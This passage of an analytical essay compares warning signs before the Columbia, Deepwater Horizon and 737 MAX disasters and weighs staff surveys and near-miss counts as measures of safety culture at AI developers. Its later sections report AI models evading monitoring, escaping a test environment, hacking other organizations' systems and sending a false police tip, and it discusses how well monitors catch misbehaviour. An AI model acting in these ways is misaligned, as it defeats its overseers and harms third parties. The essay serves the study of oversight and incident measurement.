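Warnings from staff varied widely in value. In November 2016 a senior Boeing pilot told a colleague in a message that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator, a specific, testable observation. In 2017 another employee wrote that clowns had designed the aircraft and monkeys supervised them. That line became famous, but it is weaker evidence because people also complain about their employers at companies that never have an accident. In a 2016 internal survey, engineers who checked designs on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure, and the value of those reports fell somewhere between the two.

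The most direct warning came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On June 9, 2018, he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Employees were exhausted and were doing jobs out of sequence because parts arrived late. Pierson recommended stopping the production line, but Boeing kept it running. After the Lion Air crash, he wrote to the chief executive and later to the board.

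The House report supports what Pierson said about conditions in the factory, and his law firm, Constantine Cannon, presents it as confirmation of these concerns. However, the committee traced the crashes mainly to the design and certification of MCAS. Pierson had described an organization under strain but had not identified the problem with MCAS.

FAA analysts also warned of the danger in December 2018, estimating that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed three months later. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA decided other questions in Boeing's favour against its own inspectors' recommendations.

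### The signs side by side

The lead times below run to the accident itself, or to the first 737 MAX crash unless the table says otherwise.

| Accident | Sign | Lead time | Who could see it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | Foam loss from the bipod ramp | 19 years | NASA and contractors | Explained away as an acceptable risk |
| Columbia | Deep staff cuts | Up to 10 years | The public | NASA reversed course in 2000, in part |
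| Columbia | Fixed date for Node 2 | Over a year | Staff, and partly the public | Senior managers denied undue pressure |
| Columbia | Requests for images | 15 days | NASA, contractors and the military | Managers stopped the effort |
| Deepwater Horizon | Overdue maintenance | 7 months | BP and Transocean | The rig moved on to Macondo |
| Deepwater Horizon | North Sea near miss | 4 months | Transocean | Lessons did not reach the crew |
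| Deepwater Horizon | Slow reaction at Macondo | 43 days | BP and Transocean | BP investigated only the geology |
| Deepwater Horizon | Five changes of plan | 1 week | BP and the rig crew | No formal risk assessment on record |
| Deepwater Horizon | Abnormal pressure test | Hours | The rig crew | Explained away |
| 737 MAX | Slow pilot response in a simulator | About 6 years | Boeing | Boeing kept its assumption |
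| 737 MAX | Question about a single sensor | Almost 3 years | Boeing | Boeing kept the design |
| 737 MAX | Reports of undue pressure | About 2 years | Boeing | The problem persisted |
| 737 MAX | Factory manager's warnings | Over 4 months | Boeing | Production continued |
| 737 MAX | FAA crash estimate | 3 months before the second crash | The FAA | The fleet kept flying |

In all three cases, people were working towards a deadline or production target that left little time to deal with problems. Each organization had a test result or an anomaly that contradicted a safety assumption, but kept the assumption. In each case, someone with relevant knowledge put a concern in writing, and it went to managers who were also responsible for the schedule.

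Other signs were less consistent across the three cases. Deep staff cuts stand out only at NASA, and a maintenance backlog only on the rig. NASA and the two oil companies were reassured by a record without serious harm, but the main problem at Boeing was that information did not reach the people who needed it.

The signs with the longest lead times tended to be vague. A newspaper reader in 1996 could have known that NASA was cutting staff and that the head of the shuttle programme had resigned, but would have had no reason to think about foam. The abnormal pressure test on Deepwater Horizon pointed to the barrier that had failed, but only a few hours before the explosion. The most valuable signs were the shuttle's foam losses and the 737 MAX simulator result, because they were early and specific, but only insiders could see what they meant.

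An AI developer could produce the same kind of record. Testers might find that a model sometimes evades its monitoring and label this as a problem that must be fixed before release. If managers then relabeled it as a known issue, with a deadline after the release, they would be doing what NASA did with the foam in October 2002. An auditor could search for relabeled problems and check whether new evidence justified each change. This would be harder at a company that makes its decisions in conversation, because there would be fewer records like the slides and minutes from NASA's formal reviews.

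### How often the same signs mean nothing

Perrow's sampling problem applies to all three inquiries, since investigators took up these cases only after people had died. Cases that harm no one are easily overlooked. The North Sea near miss, for example, closely resembled the Macondo blowout but drew wide attention only after the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

Foam loss is one of the few warning signs for which there is a count of harmless cases. NASA had usable images of the left side of the bipod ramp for 72 flights. The ramp lost foam on seven of them, and one of the seven ended in disaster. If NASA had raised an alarm after each loss, six of the seven alarms would have counted as false based on the outcome of the flight, even though the hazard was real.

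The broader signs, such as staff cuts and tight schedules, are much less reliable warnings. The shuttle flew 87 successful missions between its return to service after Challenger and Columbia's last launch, many of them after the staff cuts. The two flights before Columbia's were under the same deadline, and both landed safely. The Board wrote that aggressive schedules are often a sign of a healthy institution, and noted that a 1994 review had called the early budget cuts a "healthy tightening up". A tight schedule is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it becomes more worrying when people drop tests or move safety deadlines to meet it.

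The Board also came close to finding a false pattern in the foam losses because cameras had captured some orbiters more often than others. Five of the seven known losses had happened on Columbia's flights, which looked like a trend that NASA should have noticed. But NASA had images of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions and only 14 of Discovery's 30. An AI developer that tests its models thoroughly and logs every anomaly may likewise look worse than a rival that does little testing.

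### Organizations that rarely fail

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organizations. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power plant. The people they watched trained constantly, and in a crisis they let whoever knew most decide, regardless of rank. Later writers in this tradition tell of a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the commander publicly commended the sailor.

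The Columbia Board similarly compared NASA with the US Navy's submarine safety and nuclear propulsion programmes, which face comparable hazards. Leaders in the nuclear programme asked for minority opinions and examined a decision more closely if there were none. At NASA, the engineers who wanted images had to show a requirement for them.

These studies suggest that good and bad organizations both face pressure and anomalies but respond to them differently, so the last column of the table is more informative than the second. At an AI developer, good evidence of a healthy culture would be a case in which an evaluator delayed a release over a problem that proved minor, yet faced no repercussions.

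But the research has the reverse weakness, because it studied organizations chosen for their success, and a clean record can also be luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, and found a series of alarming close calls that the organizations involved had often played down. The Navy also differs from NASA in budget, secrecy and the number of similar vessels it runs, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of culture.

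### What happened once the signs were known

Earlier inquiries had told both NASA and Boeing what to look for, giving each a second chance. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission criticized schedule pressure, poor trend analysis and a "silent" safety system. It recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created the office but withheld that authority, and each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the old practices had returned by the eve of the Columbia accident.

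On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the plug during production to allow a repair, and whoever closed it left out the four bolts that should have held it in place. There was no record of the removal. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory staff. It also faulted the FAA for failing to ensure that Boeing dealt with repeated problems in how workers removed parts and documented the removals.

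This was much closer to what Pierson had warned about than the 2018 and 2019 crashes were. The House committee had published his warnings in September 2020, so for more than three years anyone could have treated them as a prediction about the Renton factory. One correct prediction does not establish a rule, particularly as it included no defect or date, but it does suggest that a credible warning should stay open even when the next accident has a different cause.

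Congress had also ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture after the crashes. The FAA convened a panel before the door plug failed, and the panel reported in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture, and found that some employees were unsure how to use the channels for reporting concerns. Boeing had by then reorganized the unit of engineers who act on the FAA's behalf, partly to protect them from the kind of pressure they had reported in 2016. The panel concluded that the change had made retaliation by managers less likely but still possible.

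## Staff surveys and whether they predict accidents

In a safety-climate survey, employees rate how strongly they agree with statements about how their workplace treats safety. A company can use one to learn what staff think before an accident, whereas investigators usually find out only after people have died. Such surveys are cheap, and researchers have often compared the results with accident records.

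### How a questionnaire becomes a score

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, describe a survey that covered nearly every nuclear power plant in the United States. Its designers began with 110 statements taken from industry guidance, earlier research and the advice of nuclear experts. One was "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Staff answered on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or said they did not know.

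In the summer of 2010 the organizers invited 6,333 randomly chosen people, about 100 at each site, to take the survey. Just under half replied, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 at each of 63 sites. In half of these answers, the researchers found nine groups of statements that the same person tended to answer similarly, on subjects such as management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns and the quality of training. They then dropped 50 statements, mostly for confusing people, repeating other statements or having little to do with the rest, and tested the remaining 60 on the other half of the answers.

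They also had to check that people at the same site answered more alike than people at different sites, because otherwise a site's average would not have reflected anything its staff had in common. The answers passed this check, so each site's score was the mean of its staff's answers. The average score was 5.61 out of 7.

Morrow and colleagues point out that there is no established threshold for a healthy safety culture, so a score such as 5.61 is informative only when compared with other sites' scores or the same site's earlier ones. The wording of the statements also matters: people gave an average of 6.54 to statements about their own duties, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and those answers had little connection with how the plants performed.

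An average can also hide differences between ranks. According to *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, managers almost always rate safety culture higher than the people who do the work. A company can therefore raise its score just by surveying more managers.

### Injuries before and after the survey

Researchers usually express the link between survey scores and accidents as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A negative correlation means that higher scores go with fewer accidents, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other statistically accounts for. At a correlation of −0.30, survey scores account for 9 percent of the variation in accidents.

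*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies. Individuals' survey answers had a correlation of only −0.14 with their accidents and injuries, across 27,639 people, while the average answers of whole work groups or organizations had a correlation of −0.39 with their accidents, across 421 of them. One likely reason is that a shared view affects behaviour more than one person's opinion does. Another is that most individuals have no injury in a given year, whereas a group has enough injuries to compare.

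The link between a poor climate and injuries was, if anything, stronger in studies that counted injuries from medical or official records than in those that asked staff to remember them. It therefore does not seem to come from gloomy people reporting both bad management and more injuries. But only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time, so most could not show whether a poor climate came before the injuries.

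Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, compared studies that surveyed groups before counting injuries with studies that counted injuries first. The correlation between safety climate and injuries was −0.24 across 448 groups when the survey came first, and −0.29 across 251 groups when the injury count came first. Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, but the second correlation suggests that people lower their opinion of a workplace after they see colleagues get hurt, so a bad score can be a lagging indicator.

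Only the −0.24 correlation measures prediction, and it is modest. If scores and injuries both followed a bell curve, roughly 58 of every 100 groups with below-average scores would later have above-average injuries, compared with 50 if scores and injuries were unrelated. The correlation also varied so much between studies that some workplaces may have none. It weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, which averaged about nine months. A developer that surveys its staff every two years may therefore be relying on outdated results for much of that time.

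Staff's views of management's commitment to safety correlated at −0.30 with later injuries, one of the most consistent results. Questions about how dangerous the job is were misleading. Including them strengthened the surveys' link with past injuries, but a firefighter can truthfully call the work dangerous at a station that takes every precaution. AI staff could likewise believe their technology is extremely dangerous and still think their employer handles it well.

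### Nuclear plants and chemical works

Most of this research concerns injuries to workers, often minor ones. A survey that predicts injuries might fail to detect the conditions for a disaster, as the injury rate did at Texas City. The study by Morrow and colleagues is more relevant to disasters because it compared each site's survey score with measures of how well the plant ran. The table gives some of the correlations for the year of the survey and the year after. With 63 sites, a correlation weaker than about 0.25 in either direction could easily be due to chance, and "n.s." marks results that were not statistically significant.

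| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns that people reported to the regulator | −0.21 (n.s.) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that pointed to a wider weakness | −0.39 | −0.20 (n.s.) |
| Events due to human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (n.s.) |
| Impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (n.s.) | −0.31 |
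| Injuries to workers | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.25 (n.s.) |

The right-hand column is the better test, because the 2010 figures include events from the months before the survey, which could have shaped the answers. Survey scores from one summer had some connection with unplanned shutdowns the next year, but accounted for only about 7 percent of the differences between sites. Morrow and colleagues call their findings exploratory because they come from a single survey and cannot establish cause.

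The overall score had no significant link with worker injuries in either year. That fits the distinction between personal and process safety, and it suggests that a survey should ask about the specific hazard of concern. At an AI developer, a general questionnaire on workplace safety would cover trips and falls rather than the risks from AI systems.

Staff also took more concerns to the regulator at sites where colleagues were less inclined to question things. The correlation was −0.41 in the same year and −0.48 the following year, among the strongest in the study. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people may go to the regulator when they lose confidence in the company's internal ways of resolving problems.

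Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, ran a similar test at 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer, using answers from 7,728 employees. Sites where staff rated routine housekeeping better had fewer small fires and explosions over the following year (correlation −0.44). Sites where staff said safety problems were corrected promptly also tended to have fewer of these incidents (−0.34). Answers about whether operators could shut down equipment when a safety device failed had no clear link with any type of incident.

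Payne and colleagues compared 12 survey statements with 12 categories of incident in the year before and the year after the survey, which makes 288 correlations. Chance alone would produce about 14 statistically significant correlations, and they found 15. All 15 were in the expected direction and 14 involved the same two statements, so the pattern is probably more than noise, but it needs confirmation at another company.

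The manufacturer's most severe category, which included property damage above $150,000, had so few incidents that the researchers had to leave it out. The nuclear survey had the same limitation because no American reactor melted down in 2010 or 2011. As with the refinery indicators, the evidence covers only the smaller failures that sometimes precede disasters, and survey answers are only weakly linked even to those.

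### Three surveys before known failures

Lloyd's Register, a British company that inspects ships and offshore rigs, surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon in March 2010, about a month before the rig exploded. The company told Energy Voice that Transocean had commissioned the work to understand its safety culture and assess its equipment. At least 40 workers took part, according to the World Socialist Web Site's account of the leaked report (2010).

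Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) reports that almost all the workers felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the matter was within the rig's immediate control. But only about half felt they could report actions leading to a risky situation without reprisal. *From a Transocean Survey* (2010), a blog post quoting The New York Times, adds that the surveyors traced this fear to decisions in Houston, not to the rig's own leaders. Urbina's *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010) reports that some workers also told the surveyors that drilling took priority over planned maintenance. BP's auditors had found the same problem in the maintenance records six months earlier.

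A single question about whether people could speak up would have given a reassuring result. The useful information was the difference between workers' answers about matters the rig controlled and their answers about decisions made in Houston. At an AI developer, an evaluator might trust a team leader completely and still doubt that the chief executive would delay a launch, so a survey should ask about the two separately.

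The survey answers did not point to the cement or to the pressure test that the crew misread. Fear of blame was not unusual at Transocean, either. British inspectors found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance" across four of its North Sea rigs in 2009, according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*, and none of those rigs exploded.

Boeing ran a narrower survey in November 2016, asking the engineers who certified designs on the FAA's behalf about pressure from managers. According to the House committee's report on the 737 MAX, 39 percent of those who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. There is no published figure from another manufacturer for comparison, but the lack of a benchmark matters less here because these engineers were standing in for a regulator and their work depended on freedom from such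 pressure.

Staff on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil platform, described it favourably in a safety-culture survey before a blowout there. On November 28, 2004, gas escaped from a well beneath the platform and surrounded it, with more than 200 people aboard. The gas did not ignite, and nobody died. Norway's petroleum safety regulator found serious failures throughout the planning and execution of the work on the well. The Norwegian researcher Stian Antonsen later compared the survey with these findings and found that they hardly matched. He concluded that questionnaires are a poor way to predict whether an organization is heading for an accident.

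Staff may give favorable survey answers even when safety is eroding. People who have stopped noticing a shortcut will not report it as a problem, and staff who believe in a procedure may still skip it when work runs late. If departures from procedure have become normal in the way Vaughan described, staff may sincerely say they are satisfied. Good results are therefore much weaker evidence about safety than bad ones, which deserve investigation.

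### What Europe asks of AI developers

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, mentions staff surveys. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories of the code's safety and security chapter promise to promote a "healthy risk culture" among the people responsible for managing severe risks.

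The Code gives examples of what would indicate such a culture. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions about risk. Those who assess risks are independent enough, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report. The company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against people who take information to the authorities. Another example is anonymous surveys finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and are familiar with the framework.

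Because these are only examples, a developer can sign the Code without running a survey. The Code does not specify questions or a minimum response rate, or require anyone to publish the results. Its suggested topics omit the one that best predicted accidents in Beus and colleagues' analysis, which was whether staff believe that management is committed to safety. An employee could know every reporting channel and feel comfortable using them, but still expect management to put the launch date ahead of safety.

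No major AI developer appears to have published a safety-climate survey of its staff, though they could do so fairly easily. Anthropic published a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers in December 2025, but it was about how they used AI in their work.

### A letter and a news report

Without survey results, outsiders have to rely on what employees choose to reveal. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

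A letter with 1,100 signatures has many signers, and signing such a letter can harm someone professionally. But 1,100 people would be 11 percent of a workforce of 10,000 and about 2 percent of one of 50,000. People who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the letter. The request also concerned government policy and competition between companies, so someone who trusted their own employer completely could sign it because they distrusted its rivals.

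*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) relates more closely to safety climate. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, and that those models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

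Doubts about a model are not necessarily a sign of a weak safety culture. If evaluators say a model is unsafe and the company holds it back, the safeguards are working. Two other parts of the report are more worrying. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. These complaints are about management's commitment, and survey answers on that subject have predicted injuries best. The nuclear results also give some reason to pay attention when staff take their concerns outside the company.

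OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even when this puts the company at a disadvantage. It also pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to allow for more security. Such a delay is better evidence than a promise, but outsiders would need to know how long it lasted and what the company gave up. As Mills reports the replies, neither company addressed how many employees share the doubts.

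The report can't settle that either. Its two dozen sources could represent most of the research staff or a small, unhappy minority, and some of them worked outside the two companies. Reporters seek out people with something to say, and those people choose whether to talk. The sources did not all answer the same question, and nobody asked a comparable group a year earlier, so the report can't show a trend. It establishes that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but the word "many" doesn't show how common they are.

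### What would give a rate

A developer could get a usable figure by having an outside body ask its whole research and safety staff the same few questions several times a year. One question might be whether management would delay a launch if evaluators found a serious problem the week before. The outside body would publish the share who said yes, the response rate and separate results for managers and evaluators.

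Small changes would still mean little. Suppose 60 percent of a random sample of 100 people from a large staff say yes to a survey question. If another 100 are sampled three months later, a fall of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance. Surveying everyone removes most of that problem, provided that nearly everyone answers.

Departures can distort even a complete survey. If 70 people in a team of 100 trust management on safety, and 15 of the other 30 resign without being replaced, the share who trust management rises from 70 percent to 82 percent, although no one has changed their mind. The outside body should therefore ask departing staff the same questions and publish their answers beside those of the staff who stayed.

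## Near-miss reports and why a falling count can be bad news

A near-miss report describes a specific event that someone saw or took part in, whereas a survey collects opinions. Such reports can reveal a weak safeguard before anyone gets hurt, and airlines, hospitals and factories have gathered them for decades. The number of reports depends on how often things nearly go wrong and on how willing staff are to report it. When a safety culture erodes, close calls may become more common while staff become less willing to report them.

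### How aviation gets people to report

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same high ground on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines' pilots. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide for American pilots, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to the lack of information sharing that investigators found after a crash that year.

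The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, but pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could fine them and suspend their licences. In August the FAA arranged for NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to receive and analyse the reports instead.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics report events to NASA on a form with a strip for their name and contact details. NASA can use the strip to ask follow-up questions, then stamps it and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy. NASA also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to seek identities or use the reports to punish anyone, and it states that no breach of confidentiality has occurred under NASA's management. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents,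 which NASA passes on with the names attached.

A pilot who reports also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record a finding against the pilot. However, it will not impose a fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
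- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have known about it.

This arrangement gives people a reason to report, but it also makes the count hard to interpret. AOPA notes that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver. *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (Gilbert, 2007) explains that each person needs a separate report to get it, so a captain and first officer may file two reports about the same mistake. More ASRS reports could mean more danger, more flights or more pilots worried about penalties. The reports are therefore much better for learning what can go wrong than for measuring how often it does.

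### Better-led hospital units, more errors

Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson's 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, reported more drug errors in well-led hospital teams, the opposite of what she had expected. Psych Safety describes the study in a summary with the same title.

"Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done" (1996) covered eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reviewing patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. A questionnaire about leadership and teamwork was answered by 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists. Units had more detected errors when their staff gave higher ratings to the nurse manager's coaching (correlation 0.74) and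 to the unit's performance (0.76).

The result persisted when Edmondson controlled for how ill the patients were. Several findings supported her explanation that staff in open units were more willing to reveal mistakes. Errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with good coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that also appeared in charts. Unpreventable drug reactions had no link with leadership. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the questionnaires, ranked the units by openness, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except in one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

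With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so her data do not show that open units were safer.

Later evidence is mixed. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a systematic review, found that better attitudes went with fewer medication errors in four of six studies, which lends some support to what Edmondson originally expected. *Psychological safety and patient safety* reviewed nine studies of whether patients are safer where staff feel able to speak up, and only five found a significant link. A low count can be good news, but the count alone is not enough to establish that.

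Edmondson told Harvard Magazine (*Secret Errors Kill*, 2001) that the differences she saw were characteristic of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and could appear between wards of the same hospital. An AI developer's company-wide total could likewise combine reports from one team that reports everything and another that reports almost nothing.

### How much goes unreported

Accidents can go unreported at two stages, according to Washington State University's *Accident under reporting and safety climate*. An employee may not tell the employer, or the employer may not tell the regulator.

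Probst and Estrada studied the first stage in 2010. They surveyed 425 employees in five industries with a moderate or high risk of injury, asking about the accidents they had experienced and the ones they had reported. For every accident employees reported, they left 2.48 unreported, so employers heard about fewer than three in ten. Under-reporting was worse where the safety climate was poor or supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently. The figures rely on employees' memories, and the same employees rated the safety climate.

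*Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites another study by Probst and colleagues, which found that organizations with a poor safety climate left 81 percent of eligible injuries unreported, compared with 47 percent at those with a good one. If two such organizations each had 100 eligible injuries, the one with the poor climate would report 19 and the other 53, so the first would look almost three times as safe.

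Official injury statistics have the same problem. Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto matched a US government survey of employers with compensation claims in Washington State in *Unreported Workers' Compensation Claims to the BLS Survey of Occupational Injuries*. They estimated that employers had reported about 70 percent of the claims to the survey. The share was 61 percent at workplaces with 11 to 49 employees and 86 percent at those with 1,000 or more, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percentage of claims reported in the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. Large employers can therefore look more dangerous than small ones simply because they keep better records.

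Fear of losing their jobs can lead employees to have more accidents but report fewer. *Job insecurity and accident under reporting* analysed answers from 786 employees in the United States and 563 in Italy. Employees who felt insecure in their jobs were more likely to have had an accident, and their insecurity could also deter them from reporting it. A drop in reports after layoffs is therefore especially suspect.

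Safety climate and fear explain only part of underreporting. *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* reviewed 20 studies, in which between 20 and 91 percent of injured or ill workers had not reported, and found no consistent link between underreporting and safety climate. Some people don't know how to report. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, underreporting was about 56 percent more common among nurses who understood the procedure poorly. Attending recent safety training made no difference.

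Most of these studies concern injuries, which cause pain and often leave a medical record. Near misses may leave no trace, so staff probably report an even smaller share of them.

### Fewer reports from more events

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = events × share that staff notice × share of those that staff report

Suppose there are 1,000 near misses in a year. Staff notice 40 percent of them and report half of those, which makes 200 reports. The next year there are 1,200 near misses. Staff again notice 40 percent but report only a quarter of those, which makes 120 reports. Reports have fallen by 40 percent even though near misses have risen by 20 percent.

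Other changes could have produced the same 120 reports:

| What changed | Events | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 200 |
| Staff stop reporting | 1,200 | 40% | 25% | 120 |
| Staff notice less | 1,200 | 20% | 50% | 120 |
| The work becomes safer | 600 | 40% | 50% | 120 |

A manager who sees only the last column cannot tell success from failure. Extra measures can help separate the causes.

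An outside body can find out whether people are keeping quiet by asking staff anonymously how many close calls they saw in the past three months and how many they reported. If they saw as many as before but reported fewer, the problem is reluctance to report. If they saw fewer, the work may be safer or people may be paying less attention.

Automated detection helps with that second question because it doesn't depend on whether staff are willing to report. Suppose software logs 150 near misses in the first year, and staff also reported 30 of them, or 20 percent. If staff reported 20 percent of all near misses and filed 200 reports, the total was 1,000. In the second year the software logs 180, of which staff reported 18, or 10 percent. Staff reports fell to 120, but the estimated total rose to 1,200. This method assumes that the software and the staff don't tend to catch the same events. In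 practice both are likely to catch the obvious ones, which makes the estimated total too low.

The severity of reported events can provide another clue. Frightened staff may stop reporting small events but still report the ones they can't hide. A falling total with a rising share of serious events is consistent with that, although it could also mean that a new hazard has appeared.

Time to closure, the time between a report and the completion of the repair or change it calls for, may give the earliest warning. Injured workers say one reason they stay silent is that managers didn't respond to earlier reports. If closure times lengthen for several months and reports then fall, staff may have concluded that reporting is pointless. Someone should also check a sample of closed reports to confirm that the problems were actually fixed.

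### The claim of a fixed ratio

Some companies use minor events to forecast major ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In his 1931 book, *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he wrote that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major one. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed accident reports from nearly 300 companies and arrived at a ratio of 600 near misses to every serious injury. If such a ratio were fixed, halving the minor events would halve the major ones.

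The evidence for a fixed ratio is poor. The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original records are not available. Heinrich's and Bird's numbers also differ. Any ratio based on reports changes when reporting does. If staff report only half of Heinrich's 300 harmless accidents, the ratio becomes 150 to 1 without any change in danger.

Heinrich was writing about similar accidents, but many people who used his ratio dropped that condition. Small leaks may well be a sign of large ones to come, because the same corroded pipe can cause both. But at Texas City, injuries fell while leaks rose. Even for a single hazard, the ratio can be far from Heinrich's. One of the seven known losses of foam from the shuttle's bipod ramp destroyed a spacecraft. Near misses can show that a particular safeguard is weak, but a company cannot predict how many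 disasters it will have by dividing its near misses by 300.

### Tens of thousands of episodes at AI developers

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of September 26, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behaviour. According to the article's sources, the episodes came from internal testing and real use. The models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and most episodes were not known to have caused harm.

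The total combines episodes from stress tests, in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with episodes from routine work, which are much closer to near misses. A carmaker that wrecks 100 cars in crash tests has not had 100 accidents, and a developer that runs harder stress tests should expect more failures.

The number of runs matters too. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. 30,000 episodes would be 10 percent of 300,000 runs but only 1 percent of 3 million. The article does give a rate for one experiment, in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its closed test environment in 1.5 percent of runs. That rate cannot be applied to ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the experiment so that the model could not complete its task any other way.

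The definition of a near miss can change the count by orders of magnitude. The Axios figure covers any step that outside evaluators would consider problematic. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 actions by two models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That article concerned attempts to compromise other organizations' systems, a much narrower category. The two figures do not conflict, and comparing them does not show whether the problem grew between August and September.

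A count can also rise because people have started looking. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents that had already happened at other firms but that nobody had discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

Heavier use and better monitoring can raise the count of near misses even when a model misbehaves less often per run. Suppose a developer carries out 500,000 runs, its model misbehaves in 1 percent of them, and its monitors catch a fifth of those episodes, for a count of 1,000. The next year it carries out a million runs with a safer model that misbehaves in 0.8 percent, and better monitors catch 60 percent of the episodes. The count rises nearly fivefold, to 4,800. The total number of episodes also grows, from 5,000 to 8,000, because the number of runs has doubled.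 A useful report would therefore include the number of runs, the rate of misbehaviour per run and an estimate of how many episodes the monitors miss. The developer could estimate this by planting known examples of misbehaviour and counting how many the monitors catch.

Recent counts can be too low because some episodes are discovered late. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September, and the police didn't learn of it until early October. A count for July that Anthropic compiled in August would have missed the event. Developers could list episodes by the date they happened, revise the counts for past months and publish the typical delay before detection. If that delay grows, monitoring is probably becoming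 less effective, even if the total is falling.

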